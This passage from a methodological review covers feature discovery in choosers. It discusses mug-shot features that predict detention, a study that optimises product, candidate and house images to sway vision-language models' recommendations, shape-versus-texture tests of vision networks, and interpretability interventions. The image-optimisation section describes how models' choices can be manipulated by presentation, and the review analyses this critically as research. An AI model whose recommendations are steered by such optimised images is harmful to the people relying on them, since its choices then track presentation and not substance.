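To find a second feature, the researchers had to hold grooming constant. They matched every detained defendant with a released one who had similar grooming and skin tone, and trained a new network on these pairs. Grooming no longer predicted detention in this data, so using it wouldn't help the new network predict detention. They used matching because they couldn't ask people to rate every intermediate face, and a network that predicted grooming was too inaccurate to use at each step. They showed the new morphs to 52 people, and about 22 per cent described a wider, fuller or heavier face. Matching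 didn't fully isolate the second feature, because some pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

Next, 343 other people rated the real mug shots on both features. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each rating. The last row controls for demographics, the four traits, people's guesses and the other new feature.

| Percentage points | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
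|---|---|---|
| Network's predicted detention | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Actual detention | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Actual detention, with controls | −1.0 | −2.6 |

Defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced were detained less often. Adding the controls hardly changes the estimate for heavy faces, but it halves the estimate for grooming to only about twice its standard error, which makes that result much less certain.

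These ratings do test the names, because if participants had imagined a difference, their name for it would be unrelated to the predictions. But the test is fairly easy to pass. With 9,604 faces, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, and many general impressions, such as competence, also correlate with the predictions. The observed correlations were stronger than 0.02, at about 0.16 for grooming and 0.20 for heavy faces.

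"Well-groomed" is also a vague label. Two people's ratings of the same faces correlated at only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings per face for the 9,604 test cases, which raises the reliability to roughly 0.64.

The researchers' main results held when they tested them on the 19,009 cases they had set aside. But the two new features and all the known ones together explain only 27 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions, so most of what the network uses remains unidentified.

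The features seem to be new to people who work in the courts, too. The researchers asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on, and none mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. After the staff guessed outcomes from mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses predicted detention about as well as the network did on the same cases, but their guesses and the network's predictions overlapped little.

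### The judges never saw the morphs

Morphing a face changes the network's prediction because the computer searched for faces that would change it. This doesn't show how a judge would respond to the altered face. The judges in the data saw the defendants in court and had evidence that the network never had.

For example, if judges often detain people who have no fixed address, and such people are often unshaven in their mug shots, the morphs will show stubble, even though shaving before the hearing would not change the judges' decisions.

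Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that they haven't established causation, but they offer some evidence for it. They had people rate the mug shots for signs of substance abuse, mental illness and low socioeconomic status, and the new features still predicted detention after controlling for each of these ratings. But the ratings are guesses from a photograph, so they can't fully replace information such as a defendant's bank balance or address.

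They also checked whether the face matters only because it reveals a real risk of rearrest. For risk to explain all of the network's predictive power, a one-unit difference in the network's prediction would have to go with a 1.14-unit difference in rearrest risk, given how strongly detention depends on predicted risk. Among released defendants, the measured difference was 0.61. Risk therefore seems to explain at most about half of that power, unless the relationship is much stronger among detained defendants, whose rearrest risk nobody could measure.

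The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which lay participants acted as judges. The researchers morphed artificial faces to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy, and randomly assigned each face a charge and a criminal record. Shown pairs of these defendants and asked whom to detain, participants more often chose the one who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effect of grooming was as large as that of moving a defendant 4 percentile points in the distribution of predicted rearrest risk, and the effect of a heavy face was as large as that of moving a defendant 6 points.

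Since the researchers assigned the morphs at random, the altered faces must have caused the difference in these choices. But the participants weren't judges, their decisions did not send anyone to jail, and they had far less information than a court. A morph towards "well-groomed" may also change other features, such as apparent age.

### Vision-language models as the choosers

Researchers can ask an AI system to choose as many times as they like, so they don't need a fitted model to stand in for it. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) studied nine vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models to recommend a product, a job candidate, a house or a hotel, with 100 images for each task. The pictures of candidates showed people who don't exist.

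An image-editing model first made each picture more appealing, with instructions not to change the object. The researchers then tried three methods of improving this edit. In their own method, three judges each choose between two edited versions and explain what would have made them choose the other. A language model turns these comments into several new edits of the losing version, and the most successful one replaces it. The process repeats until the votes are nearly even, or for 30 rounds at most.

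The second method, Visual Feedback Descent, keeps the best version so far and replaces it whenever a new edit beats it. The third, VisualTextGrad, revises the editing instructions using a critic's comments, without contests between images. The researchers assume the logistic choice rule, so an edit that wins more often has higher utility.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared original images, first edits and final versions. Both images in a pair showed the same kind of object, so an edited photograph of one backpack might be compared with the original photograph of another. They also ran the comparison with 64 people. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won against the other two, so each row adds up to about 1.5. The VLM figures are averages over the nine models.

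| Method and choosers | Original | First edit | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing versions, VLMs | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Competing versions, people | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Visual Feedback Descent, VLMs | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Visual Feedback Descent, people | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| VisualTextGrad, VLMs | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| VisualTextGrad, people | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The edits changed the VLMs' choices, and even the first edit had a large effect. People's choices shifted by almost as much, so most of the effect isn't specific to AI models.

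The difference was clearer when Cherep and colleagues compared the final versions from the three methods with each other. On average, the VLMs chose VisualTextGrad's images 19 per cent of the time and those from the competing-versions method 70 per cent of the time. The 50 people chose them 51 and 52 per cent of the time, respectively. The sample was too small to detect slight preferences, but it would have clearly shown a gap as large as the VLMs'. The contests between versions therefore seem to have added something that influences VLMs' choices but not people's.

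### Position, and whether the object stayed the same

VLMs sometimes favour whichever image comes first, so Cherep and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and discarded a choice if it changed with the order. Discarding those choices makes preferences look stronger. Suppose a model consistently chooses the edited image in 45 of 100 pairs and the original in 15, and chooses by position in the other 40. After those 40 are discarded, the edited image wins 75 per cent of the remaining pairs. Counting each discarded pair as half a win for each image gives 65 per cent. A report should therefore include the share of discarded pairs.

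The edits also have to leave the object unchanged. If the editor turns a cheap chair into a better chair, a preference for the new picture is little evidence about presentation. The researchers tested this by asking people to match ten originals with their ten final versions, with two people matching each of the 400 objects. Both people were wrong for only 11 objects, ten of which were job candidates. Near-duplicates among the original pictures probably caused two of the 11 errors.

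This test shows that people can still recognise an object among nine others, but the object may have changed. Somebody can match a house to its original even if it has gained a swimming pool. Common edits included adding pools, outdoor kitchens and new garage doors to houses, and marble tables to hotels. A buyer has good reason to prefer a house with a pool. Cherep and colleagues concede that the boundary between presentation and substance is fuzzy, and that some edits may make an option more useful. The shifts in choice are therefore an upper bound on the effect of presentation alone.

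### Naming the edits

To name the changes, a VLM described the visible differences between each original and its final version. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, then summarised the summaries, until a few themes covered all 100 images in a task. These are some of the themes from the competing-versions method:

| Task | Themes |
|---|---|
| Products | A furnished or outdoor setting; added props; golden light; people using the product |
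| Job candidates | Business clothes; an office background; closer framing; a smile |
| Houses | Twilight; landscaping; patios and pools; no power lines or vehicles |
| Hotels | Plants; luxurious furniture; warm light; guests and staff |

The themes describe what changed, which isn't necessarily what swayed the choice. If an editor tends to add golden light to pictures, "golden light" will become a theme even if it has no effect on the VLMs' choices. Comparing the final version with edits that lost would be more informative than comparing it with the original, because a change that is just as common in the losing edits is unlikely to explain the wins.

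The researchers also influenced the themes through their instructions. They told the judges of hotel pictures to comment on "ambiance, decor, amenities, participants, and/or staging", and the judges of pictures of job candidates to comment on context, appearance, clothing and accessories. The resulting themes include decor and guests for hotels, and suits and glasses for candidates.

The themes from the three methods were very similar, which Cherep and colleagues take as a sign that the VLMs have stable preferences. But the VLMs strongly preferred one method's images to another's. If the themes are nearly the same, they can't explain that preference. The methods may differ in how far they take each change, or in something the themes leave out.

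### Testing the themes together

Cherep and colleagues tested their themes by putting all the themes for a task into a single instruction, having the editing model apply it in one step, and letting the VLMs choose again. On the original images, these edits did better than the plain first edit for houses, hotels and job candidates, but worse for products. The result was similar on 20 new images per task, which is better evidence because those images hadn't contributed to the themes.

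The researchers suspected that products had done badly because a theme that suits backpacks may not suit beds. When they used separate themes for each category, the images were chosen 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 per cent for the plain edit. They say this strongly supports their explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.1).

The themed edits may also have won partly because they were bolder. The instruction with the themes called for substantive changes rather than small adjustments, while the plain instruction called only for a more appealing picture. A better control would have been an instruction that called for equally bold changes with unrelated themes. Even with that control, the comparison would test the themes only as a group. If twilight were the only change that made houses more appealing, a picture that combined it with a new lawn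 and no power lines would still win.

### Removing the differences again

Cherep and colleagues also tried to undo the effect by normalising the images. Before the choice, a model compared the two pictures and wrote instructions to remove every difference in features such as background, lighting and props, while keeping the objects unchanged. After three passes, the VLMs' choices were closer to even, but they still tended to favour the optimised image. Their answers also changed more often when the pictures were shown in a different order, which is consistent with there being fewer visual differences on which to base a choice.

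The researchers' estimates, averaged over the four tasks, imply that normalisation also reduced people's preference for the optimised image, from about 74 to 55 per cent. The differences it removed therefore account for much of the shift in choice. But normalisation changes many features at once, as the optimisation did, and also gives the original picture some of the properties of the optimised one, so it can't show which of the removed differences mattered.

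### One judge for all the edits

Gemini 3 Flash judged every optimisation, and the panel of three judges was the same model with three slightly different instructions. The edits it preferred also shifted the choices of the other eight VLMs, so their effect isn't specific to one model. But the search could only keep edits that Gemini 3 Flash chose. If a feature strongly affects GPT-5.2's choices but not Gemini's, the search would probably have missed it.

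The Claude models' choices may be a sign of such differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the images from Visual Feedback Descent to those from the competing versions, while most of the other models clearly preferred the competing images. To find what influences a particular model's choices, researchers should let that model judge the edits, then test the results on the others.

### Which system responded to the altered images?

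The two studies have almost opposite strengths.

| | Judges | VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer during the search | A network fitted to past decisions | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Who chose between altered images | Lay people acting as judges | All nine VLMs, and people |
| Test of the names | Independent ratings of real faces | One edit that applies all themes |
| Still missing | Judges' decisions about altered faces | The effect of each theme alone |

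Only Cherep and colleagues observed the target system's choices again, and they found that the edits as a whole change what VLMs choose. Ludwig and Mullainathan have no such evidence for judges, but they did more to check each feature's name. They had independent people measure the feature in thousands of real photographs, then related those measurements to real decisions. Nobody measured how much twilight or greenery each picture of a house contained, or checked whether pictures with more of it were chosen more often.

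Much of the difference comes from how hard it is to get a new choice. The VLM study used over 1.8 million requests to AI models. A judge decides a case once, and nobody can ask for the decision again with the same defendant better groomed.

### Following up one feature

A direct test of grooming would randomly offer some defendants a shave, a comb and a clean shirt before the hearing, then compare detention rates. If the offer lowered detention from 23 to 21 per cent, a difference as large as the association before controls, the experiment would need about 6,700 defendants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Because detention can depend on whether the defendant pays bail as well as on the judge's decision, the experiment should record the judge's order and the payment of bail separately.

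Researchers can't change the width of a defendant's face before a hearing, but they could give real judges written cases with morphed photographs, after checking with independent raters that the faces differ in width and not in age, grooming or attractiveness. The decisions would still be hypothetical, but judges would make them. Ludwig and Mullainathan also mention adjusting the video in remote hearings, which they admit would probably be a legal grey area, and varying the size of the screen that shows the defendant. Varying the screen size would test whether appearance matters but wouldn't identify which feature matters.

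The follow-up is much easier with VLMs. With five themes for houses, researchers could create all 32 combinations for each house. For 100 houses, that makes 3,200 images, compared with the more than 125,000 that the original study generated. A regression on the VLMs' choices would estimate the effect of each theme and show whether some work only in combination. Researchers could also remove one theme at a time from the optimised picture, a kind of test that the next section describes.

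Such an experiment needs two further checks. Editing models often change more than the instruction asks for, so people who don't know the instruction should list the differences they see between versions. One version should also go through the editor with no change requested, in case the VLMs prefer generated pictures. Cherep and colleagues partly controlled for this by running the originals through the editing model once. If the VLM still chooses a house at twilight when its garden, furniture and walls match the daylight version, the VLM relies on the twilight.

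## Removing a feature from the image or setting two in conflict

Once researchers have named a feature, such as twilight in a picture of a house, they can test it by editing images in two ways. In feature suppression, they remove or weaken the feature and measure how much the system's performance or choices change. In cue conflict, they make images in which two features point to different answers and record which answer the system gives.

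The two methods can seem to contradict each other even when both are right. Suppose a system uses the logistic rule to tell cats from elephants. In an ordinary photograph, skin texture adds 3 to the utility of the right answer and the outline adds 2.

| Image | Difference in utility | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 3 + 2 = 5 | Right 99% of the time |
| Cat's outline with elephant's skin | 3 − 2 = 1 | "Elephant" 73% of the time |
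| Texture removed | 2 | Right 88% of the time |
| Outline removed | 3 | Right 95% of the time |

The system follows texture in nearly three quarters of conflicts, yet it is still right 88 per cent of the time without any texture. Conflict tests show which of two features the system follows when they point to different answers, while suppression shows how much it depends on one feature when the others are still present.

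Most of this work is about whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. These networks were trained to name objects rather than fitted to people's choices, so both the people and the networks are target systems. The same image edits can also test a fitted model.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known conflict images come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, which gave them ten objects and three textures for each of 16 categories. The texture picture for an animal was usually a close-up of its skin or fur, while the one for a manufactured object such as a bottle was a picture filled with bottles.

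A style-transfer program then combined photographs with textures. It adjusts an image until its activations in a network are similar to the photograph's and its Gram matrices (the texture summary described earlier) are similar to the texture picture's. The researchers made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise mask, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and told people that there was no right answer. Four networks classified the same images, and the researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. If *n*_s answers match the shape and *n*_t match the texture, then

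$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither don't count.

| Chooser | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers told another ten people to go by texture. Their median response time was 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 for the group with neutral instructions. This fits the idea that people see shape first, although the groups were small.

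Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had never seen such images in training, so they might have failed because of the unfamiliar style rather than the missing texture. The researchers relied on conflict images because these look more like photographs.

The preference for texture seems to come largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when trained on the originals. To check that the repainting had removed local cues, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right label was among its top five for 70 per cent of images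 when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but for only 10 per cent when it was trained and tested on the repainted version.

Researchers still use conflict tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly follow texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shift towards shape. But which feature a network follows also depends on how prominent each one is. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes conflicts between a written word and a colour, such as a green sign that reads "STOP". CLIP followed the word when text dominated the picture, and the colour when the picture was more like a coloured icon. An experimenter can therefore get either result from the same system by choosing different images.

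### What can go wrong with conflict images

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that shape leaks into the texture of these images. A picture filled with bottles contains the outlines of bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have used an outline. Across categories, networks' accuracy on the textures correlated with their accuracy on shape-only images. Leakage would produce this correlation, but some categories may just be easier in every form.

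People also recognise the shapes in conflict images more easily than the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both in each image, they got 78 per cent of the shapes right but only 42 per cent of the textures. People's strong shape bias may therefore arise partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

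Another problem is that shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a network recognises either feature. A network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures has a shape bias of 80 per cent, and so does one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. A network's shape bias can also rise only because it has become worse at recognising texture.

Restricting the labels a network can use also changes its measured shape bias. Suppose a network's top three labels for an image are rabbit, cat and dog. If the analyst allows only cat and dog, the network is counted as recognising a cat. When networks could use all their labels, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent on average, which implies a shape bias of 16 per cent. When they could use only some, they named the shape in 20 per cent and the texture in 30 per cent,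 which implies a shape bias of 40 per cent. The restriction does, however, bring the networks' task closer to that of people, who also choose from a short list.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues add two objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The icons people clicked on showed outlines, which may have nudged their choices towards shape. Style transfer also puts the texture in the background as well as on the object, so the texture covers far more of the image than the shape does.

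The background of the conflict images affects shape-bias scores. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on a version of these images with texture only on the object. Scores rose substantially, about as much as they do when a network trains on repainted images. The networks were unchanged, so part of the original texture bias came from how the images were made.

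### Showing one feature at a time

Kim and colleagues built a replacement in which each image contains only one of the two features. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images of each. For the shape images, a program cuts out the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. The researchers then removed images that had come out badly.

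| | Conflict images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes that networks recognise | 4% | 46% |
| Textures that networks recognise | 21% | 63% |
| Shapes that people recognise | 78% | 99% |
| Textures that people recognise | 42% | 87% |
| Agreement between people on shapes | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between people on textures | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Agreement is measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The figures come from 88 people, of whom 66 saw the new images and 22 the old ones. Those who saw the old images had the harder task of giving two answers for each, so better pictures account for only part of the improvement. People chose from a short list while the networks chose from all their labels, so the table doesn't show how far networks lag behind people.

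For each feature, Kim and colleagues calculate a sensitivity from the rank *r* of the right label among all the network's labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Sensitivity is the average, across images, of 1 divided by the rank the network gives the right label. If the right label comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. The shape preference is the sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This ratio can be the same for a network that recognises 8 per cent of images by shape and 2 per cent by the other feature as for one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent, so the sensitivities should be reported as well.

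On this test, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately were more sensitive to both shape and texture. The ratio alone can mislead. Storing a network's weights less precisely to save memory raises its shape preference on the conflict images, but lowers its sensitivity to both features on the new images.

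Kim and colleagues validated the test by checking whether its results matched expectations. Four kinds of training that should favour shape all raised the shape preference significantly on the new images, but only two of them changed it significantly on the conflict images. Adversarial training, which isn't meant to favour shape, made a large difference on the conflict images and none on the new ones. These results are reasonable evidence for the test, but the reasoning is somewhat circular, since a test is most useful when expectations might be wrong. Two of the four kinds of training also had only three networks each.

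The new test measures how well a network does with one feature alone. Because it no longer sets features against each other, it can't show which one the network would favor. The shapes and textures also come from different categories, so a network might score higher on texture because it has learned to recognize strawberries better than hourglasses.

### Suppressing features one by one

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks and people lose when an edit suppresses one feature in an ordinary photograph. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second, then picked a category from a list of names or answered "not clear". Using names avoided the problem with icons.

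The table gives accuracy on the edited photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. The bilateral filter smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.

| Feature suppressed | Edit | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | Shuffle 3 × 3 tiles | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | Shuffle 6 × 6 tiles | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
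| Texture | Bilateral filter | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | Convert to grey | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture, which suggests that it does not recognise objects by texture alone. It kept 83 per cent without global shape but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the earlier conflict results may have reflected this reliance, since the textures contained pieces of outline.

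Better training more than doubled the 28 per cent without changing the architecture, so a result for one ResNet-50 doesn't hold for all of them. CLIP was closest to people on local shape, texture and global shape. But part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. A network's answer counted as right only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5, while people just had to pick it. When the researchers accepted the network's most probable label, the score rose from 28 to 36 per cent.

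The results also varied with the subject of the pictures. For 88 per cent of ImageNet's categories, accuracy fell more without local shape than without texture, but accuracy on zebras, corn and stone walls, among others, depended unusually little on local shape. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

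The evidence for local shape is a single comparison between two very different edits. The basic ResNet-50 loses slightly less from shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of tiles than from smoothing (17 against 20 per cent), but far more from shuffling a 6 × 6 grid (72 per cent). Whether shape or texture seems more important therefore depends on the tile size the experimenter chooses. Smaller tiles also break up large patterns in the texture and add more artificial edges where tiles meet.

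Burgert and colleagues checked their edits by measuring fine detail for texture and edges for shape. A bilateral filter much like the one in the experiment left 52 per cent of the texture measure, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left 18 per cent of the shape measure. Shuffling left the texture measure at exactly 100 per cent, but the formulas cap it there, so any fine detail added by the borders between tiles would not have shown up.

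### How much did each edit remove?

In the example at the start of this section, texture counted for 3 and outline for 2. Suppose an experimenter removes the whole outline in one test but only half of the texture in another. The system is right 95 per cent of the time without the outline and 97 per cent with the weakened texture, so the outline seems to matter more.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue against Burgert and colleagues that an edit can lower accuracy either because the network relies on the feature or because the edit destroys more of the information that distinguishes the categories. Measures of edges or fine detail can't show which reason applies. For instance, moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape measures, although the picture still shows the same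 thing.

They propose measuring the damage from every edit on one scale. A program describes each photograph by the strength of its coarse and fine patterns in 21 regions of the image, without using a neural network. A standard statistical method then finds the weighted sums of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unedited photographs. In that space, the researchers calculate a ratio *J*, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage is

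$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If an edit lowers *J* from 4 to 3, its SDI is 0.25. The researchers applied each edit at many strengths and compared the networks' accuracy at similar SDI values.

The ranking then reversed. At similar SDI, all five convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy when the edit suppressed texture than when it suppressed shape.

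Calibration alone can't explain the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits. They suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur, which softens everything, and suppressed shape by bending the image smoothly instead of shuffling tiles. At one typical setting of each edit, before any matching by SDI, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. The ResNet-50, for example, kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after bending. Isolating the effect of calibration would require applying it to the original filter and tile shuffling.

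Blurring also damages shape. Burgert and colleagues measured 66 per cent of the shape information remaining after a Gaussian blur and 80 per cent after the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore come from weaker outlines.

A weakness of the index is that the researchers used the same 800 photographs to find the best-separating sums and to calculate the original *J*. With up to 512 numbers per photograph, the method can separate the categories partly by chance differences between these particular photographs. Almost any edit would then lower *J*, even one that left the categories easy to tell apart. Calculating both values of *J* from photographs that weren't used to find the sums would avoid this.

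It remains unsettled whether convolutional networks need shape or texture more. Comparing systems on the same edited images is safer, because every system loses the same information. On the same shuffled photographs, people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28 per cent. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, transformers kept 84 per cent on average after blurring and convolutional networks kept 68 per cent. These differences may still come from training data rather than architecture.

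### The same pieces in a different order

Shuffling an image's tiles destroys the object's shape but leaves a picture that no longer shows anything properly. Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem with visual anagrams. Each anagram has 16 square pieces that show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a system that only registers which pieces are present can't tell them apart.

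The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step to produce an image that fits a description. At every step, the program computed one change to make the current image more like the first animal and another to make the rearranged image more like the second, then combined them. This produced 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal.

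A network scores a point only if it classifies both animals in a pair correctly. Random guessing among nine animals would succeed on average once in 81 pairs (about 1.2 per cent). A network that classifies pictures only by their pieces gives the same answer to both, so it scores zero.

| Network | Both animals right |
|---|---|
| SigLIP transformer, trained on captioned pictures | 78% |
| Transformer of the same size, trained on labels | 24% |
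| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| Networks that see only small patches | 1 to 6% |

The two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet (75 and 76 per cent), so accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal this difference. The highest-scoring networks came close to people. The results from networks that see only small patches rule out the simple trick of recognising the animals from the new edges where pieces meet.

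Training on repainted images, adversarial training and limiting how many units can be active all raise a network's shape bias, but they made little or no difference to its anagram score. Like the metamer experiments described earlier, this suggests that a network can classify images by shape when shape and texture conflict without using overall shape as people do. Across the 86 networks, shape bias and anagram scores correlated at 0.64, so they measure related but different abilities.

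A low anagram score doesn't show that a network ignores the arrangement, because the pictures are generated paintings and the network may be bad at recognising paintings. SigLIP's wider training may have helped it recognise them. It would be useful to report how often a network names one animal of a pair, the other, or neither. A network that labels both pictures "wolf" is using something they share, but one that labels the first "frog" and the second "turtle" may just be misclassifying them because of the style.

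### Controls for edited images

Before comparing two features, researchers should check that their edits remove similar amounts of information. They can use an index like SDI, ideally with the reference fitted on separate photographs, or adjust each edit until people's accuracy falls by the same amount. Because the second method matches the edits by their effect on people, it can show whether a network depends on texture more than people do, but not which feature people themselves depend on more.

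Conflict images need a similar check, because if nobody can recognise one of the features, answers will always favour the other. Researchers can show each feature separately to people who aren't in the main experiment, and drop images where either feature is hard to identify. They should also report how many answers matched neither feature. When networks could choose from all their labels on the original conflict images, only about a quarter of their answers matched either the shape or the texture, so the shape bias was calculated without the other three quarters.

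An edit can also affect a system through its side effects. Researchers can measure these with a sham edit, which adds the same artefacts but leaves the feature intact. For shuffled tiles, they could cut the photograph into the same 36 squares, leave every square where it was, and add borders as abrupt as those that shuffling produces. If a network loses 30 per cent of its accuracy from the borders alone, a loss of 72 per cent after shuffling is much weaker evidence that it relies on shape.

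Researchers should apply each edit at several strengths, since a single strength can favour either feature. Plotting accuracy against strength also shows whether a system's accuracy falls gradually or drops suddenly when the images become too strange.

Conflicts can also vary in strength. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave VLMs a picture and a text that disagreed about a quantity by only 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers first measured each model's errors with the picture alone and with the text alone. If these errors are independent, the most accurate answer weights each source in inverse proportion to its squared error, so a source with errors half as large gets four times the weight. For example, if the picture deserves a weight of 0.2 and indicates 0.60 while the text indicates 0.50, the best answer is 0.52.

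The models' average weights on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that were worst at reading pictures also fell furthest below their ideal weights. A design like this can show whether a model sensibly gives a source little weight because it reads that source badly, or underuses a source it could have used. An ordinary measure of shape bias doesn't distinguish between the two.

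A study that uses a fitted model to learn about people needs to test both on the same edited images. Suppose a network predicts which of two chairs people prefer, and the researchers smooth away the texture of the upholstery. The network's prediction changes in 35 per cent of pairs. People's choices change in 14 per cent, but they also change in 12 per cent when people see the unedited photographs twice. The network therefore relies on texture much more than people do, however well it predicts their choices between ordinary photographs. Even if both had changed in a third of the pairs, the researchers would still need to check that the changes were mostly in the same pairs and towards the same chairs.

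## Intervening inside the network or the brain

An edit to an image can affect more than the feature it targets. Smoothing away a cat's fur also softens its outline, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the fur mattered. Researchers with access to the system's internal activity can instead leave the image unchanged and alter only the activity that represents fur. If the answer changes, the choice depends on that representation. The same test shows whether a system relies on a feature that can be decoded from its activity.

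### Ablation, steering and swapping

Ablation switches off some of a system's units, or removes one pattern from their joint activity, to test whether that activity is necessary for the system to make the same choice. Steering pushes the activity along a chosen direction, which is a fixed pattern across many units. This tests whether that activity is sufficient to produce a choice while the rest of the system works as usual.

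Swapping tests whether the activity of some units is sufficient to drive a network's choice, using activity that a real image produced. Researchers record the network's activity for an image of an elephant, then show it a cat and replace the activity of some units with the values recorded for the elephant.

Suppose the example network from the previous section represents texture and outline in separate units. For a photograph of a cat, texture adds 3 to the utility of "cat" relative to "elephant", and outline adds 2.

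| Intervention while the network sees the cat | Difference in utility | Answers "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 = 5 | 99% |
| Ablate the texture units | 2 | 88% |
| Ablate the outline units | 3 | 95% |
| Swap in the elephant's texture activity | −3 + 2 = −1 | 27% |
| Swap in the elephant's outline activity | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| Steer texture to twice the elephant's value | −6 + 2 = −4 | 2% |

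The network usually still answers "cat" without its texture units, so texture contributes to the choice but isn't strictly necessary. Swapping in the elephant's texture changes most answers, but swapping in its outline doesn't. These swaps have the same effect as a cue-conflict image and don't require a program to blend two pictures, which may leave one of them hard to recognise. But researchers have to know which units carry which feature.

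### Splitting activity into components

Finding those units is often difficult, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned earlier try to separate them. An SAE learns to rebuild another network's activity from a large set of directions. If *x* is the activity for one patch of an image, the SAE approximates it as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

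Here *b* is a constant, *d*_k is a direction, and *z*_k is the strength of that direction in this patch. Training penalises large strengths as well as errors in the approximation, so most strengths are zero for any one patch. Researchers usually call the directions features, but they are patterns of activity rather than properties of an image, so "components" is less confusing. Researchers ablate a component by setting its strength to zero, and steer with it by setting the strength to a value they choose.

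The SAE only approximates the original activity, so passing activity through it can change a choice even without ablation. An experiment therefore needs a baseline with the SAE in place and every component unchanged.

### Blurring a part or removing its component

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an image edit with an ablation. The network correctly named the aircraft's family, such as the Boeing 737, in 92.2 per cent of test photographs. An SAE split the activity of the network's last stage, a grid of 7 by 7 locations, into 8,192 components. Sharma picked eight that responded most strongly to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows, or the struts between a biplane's wings.

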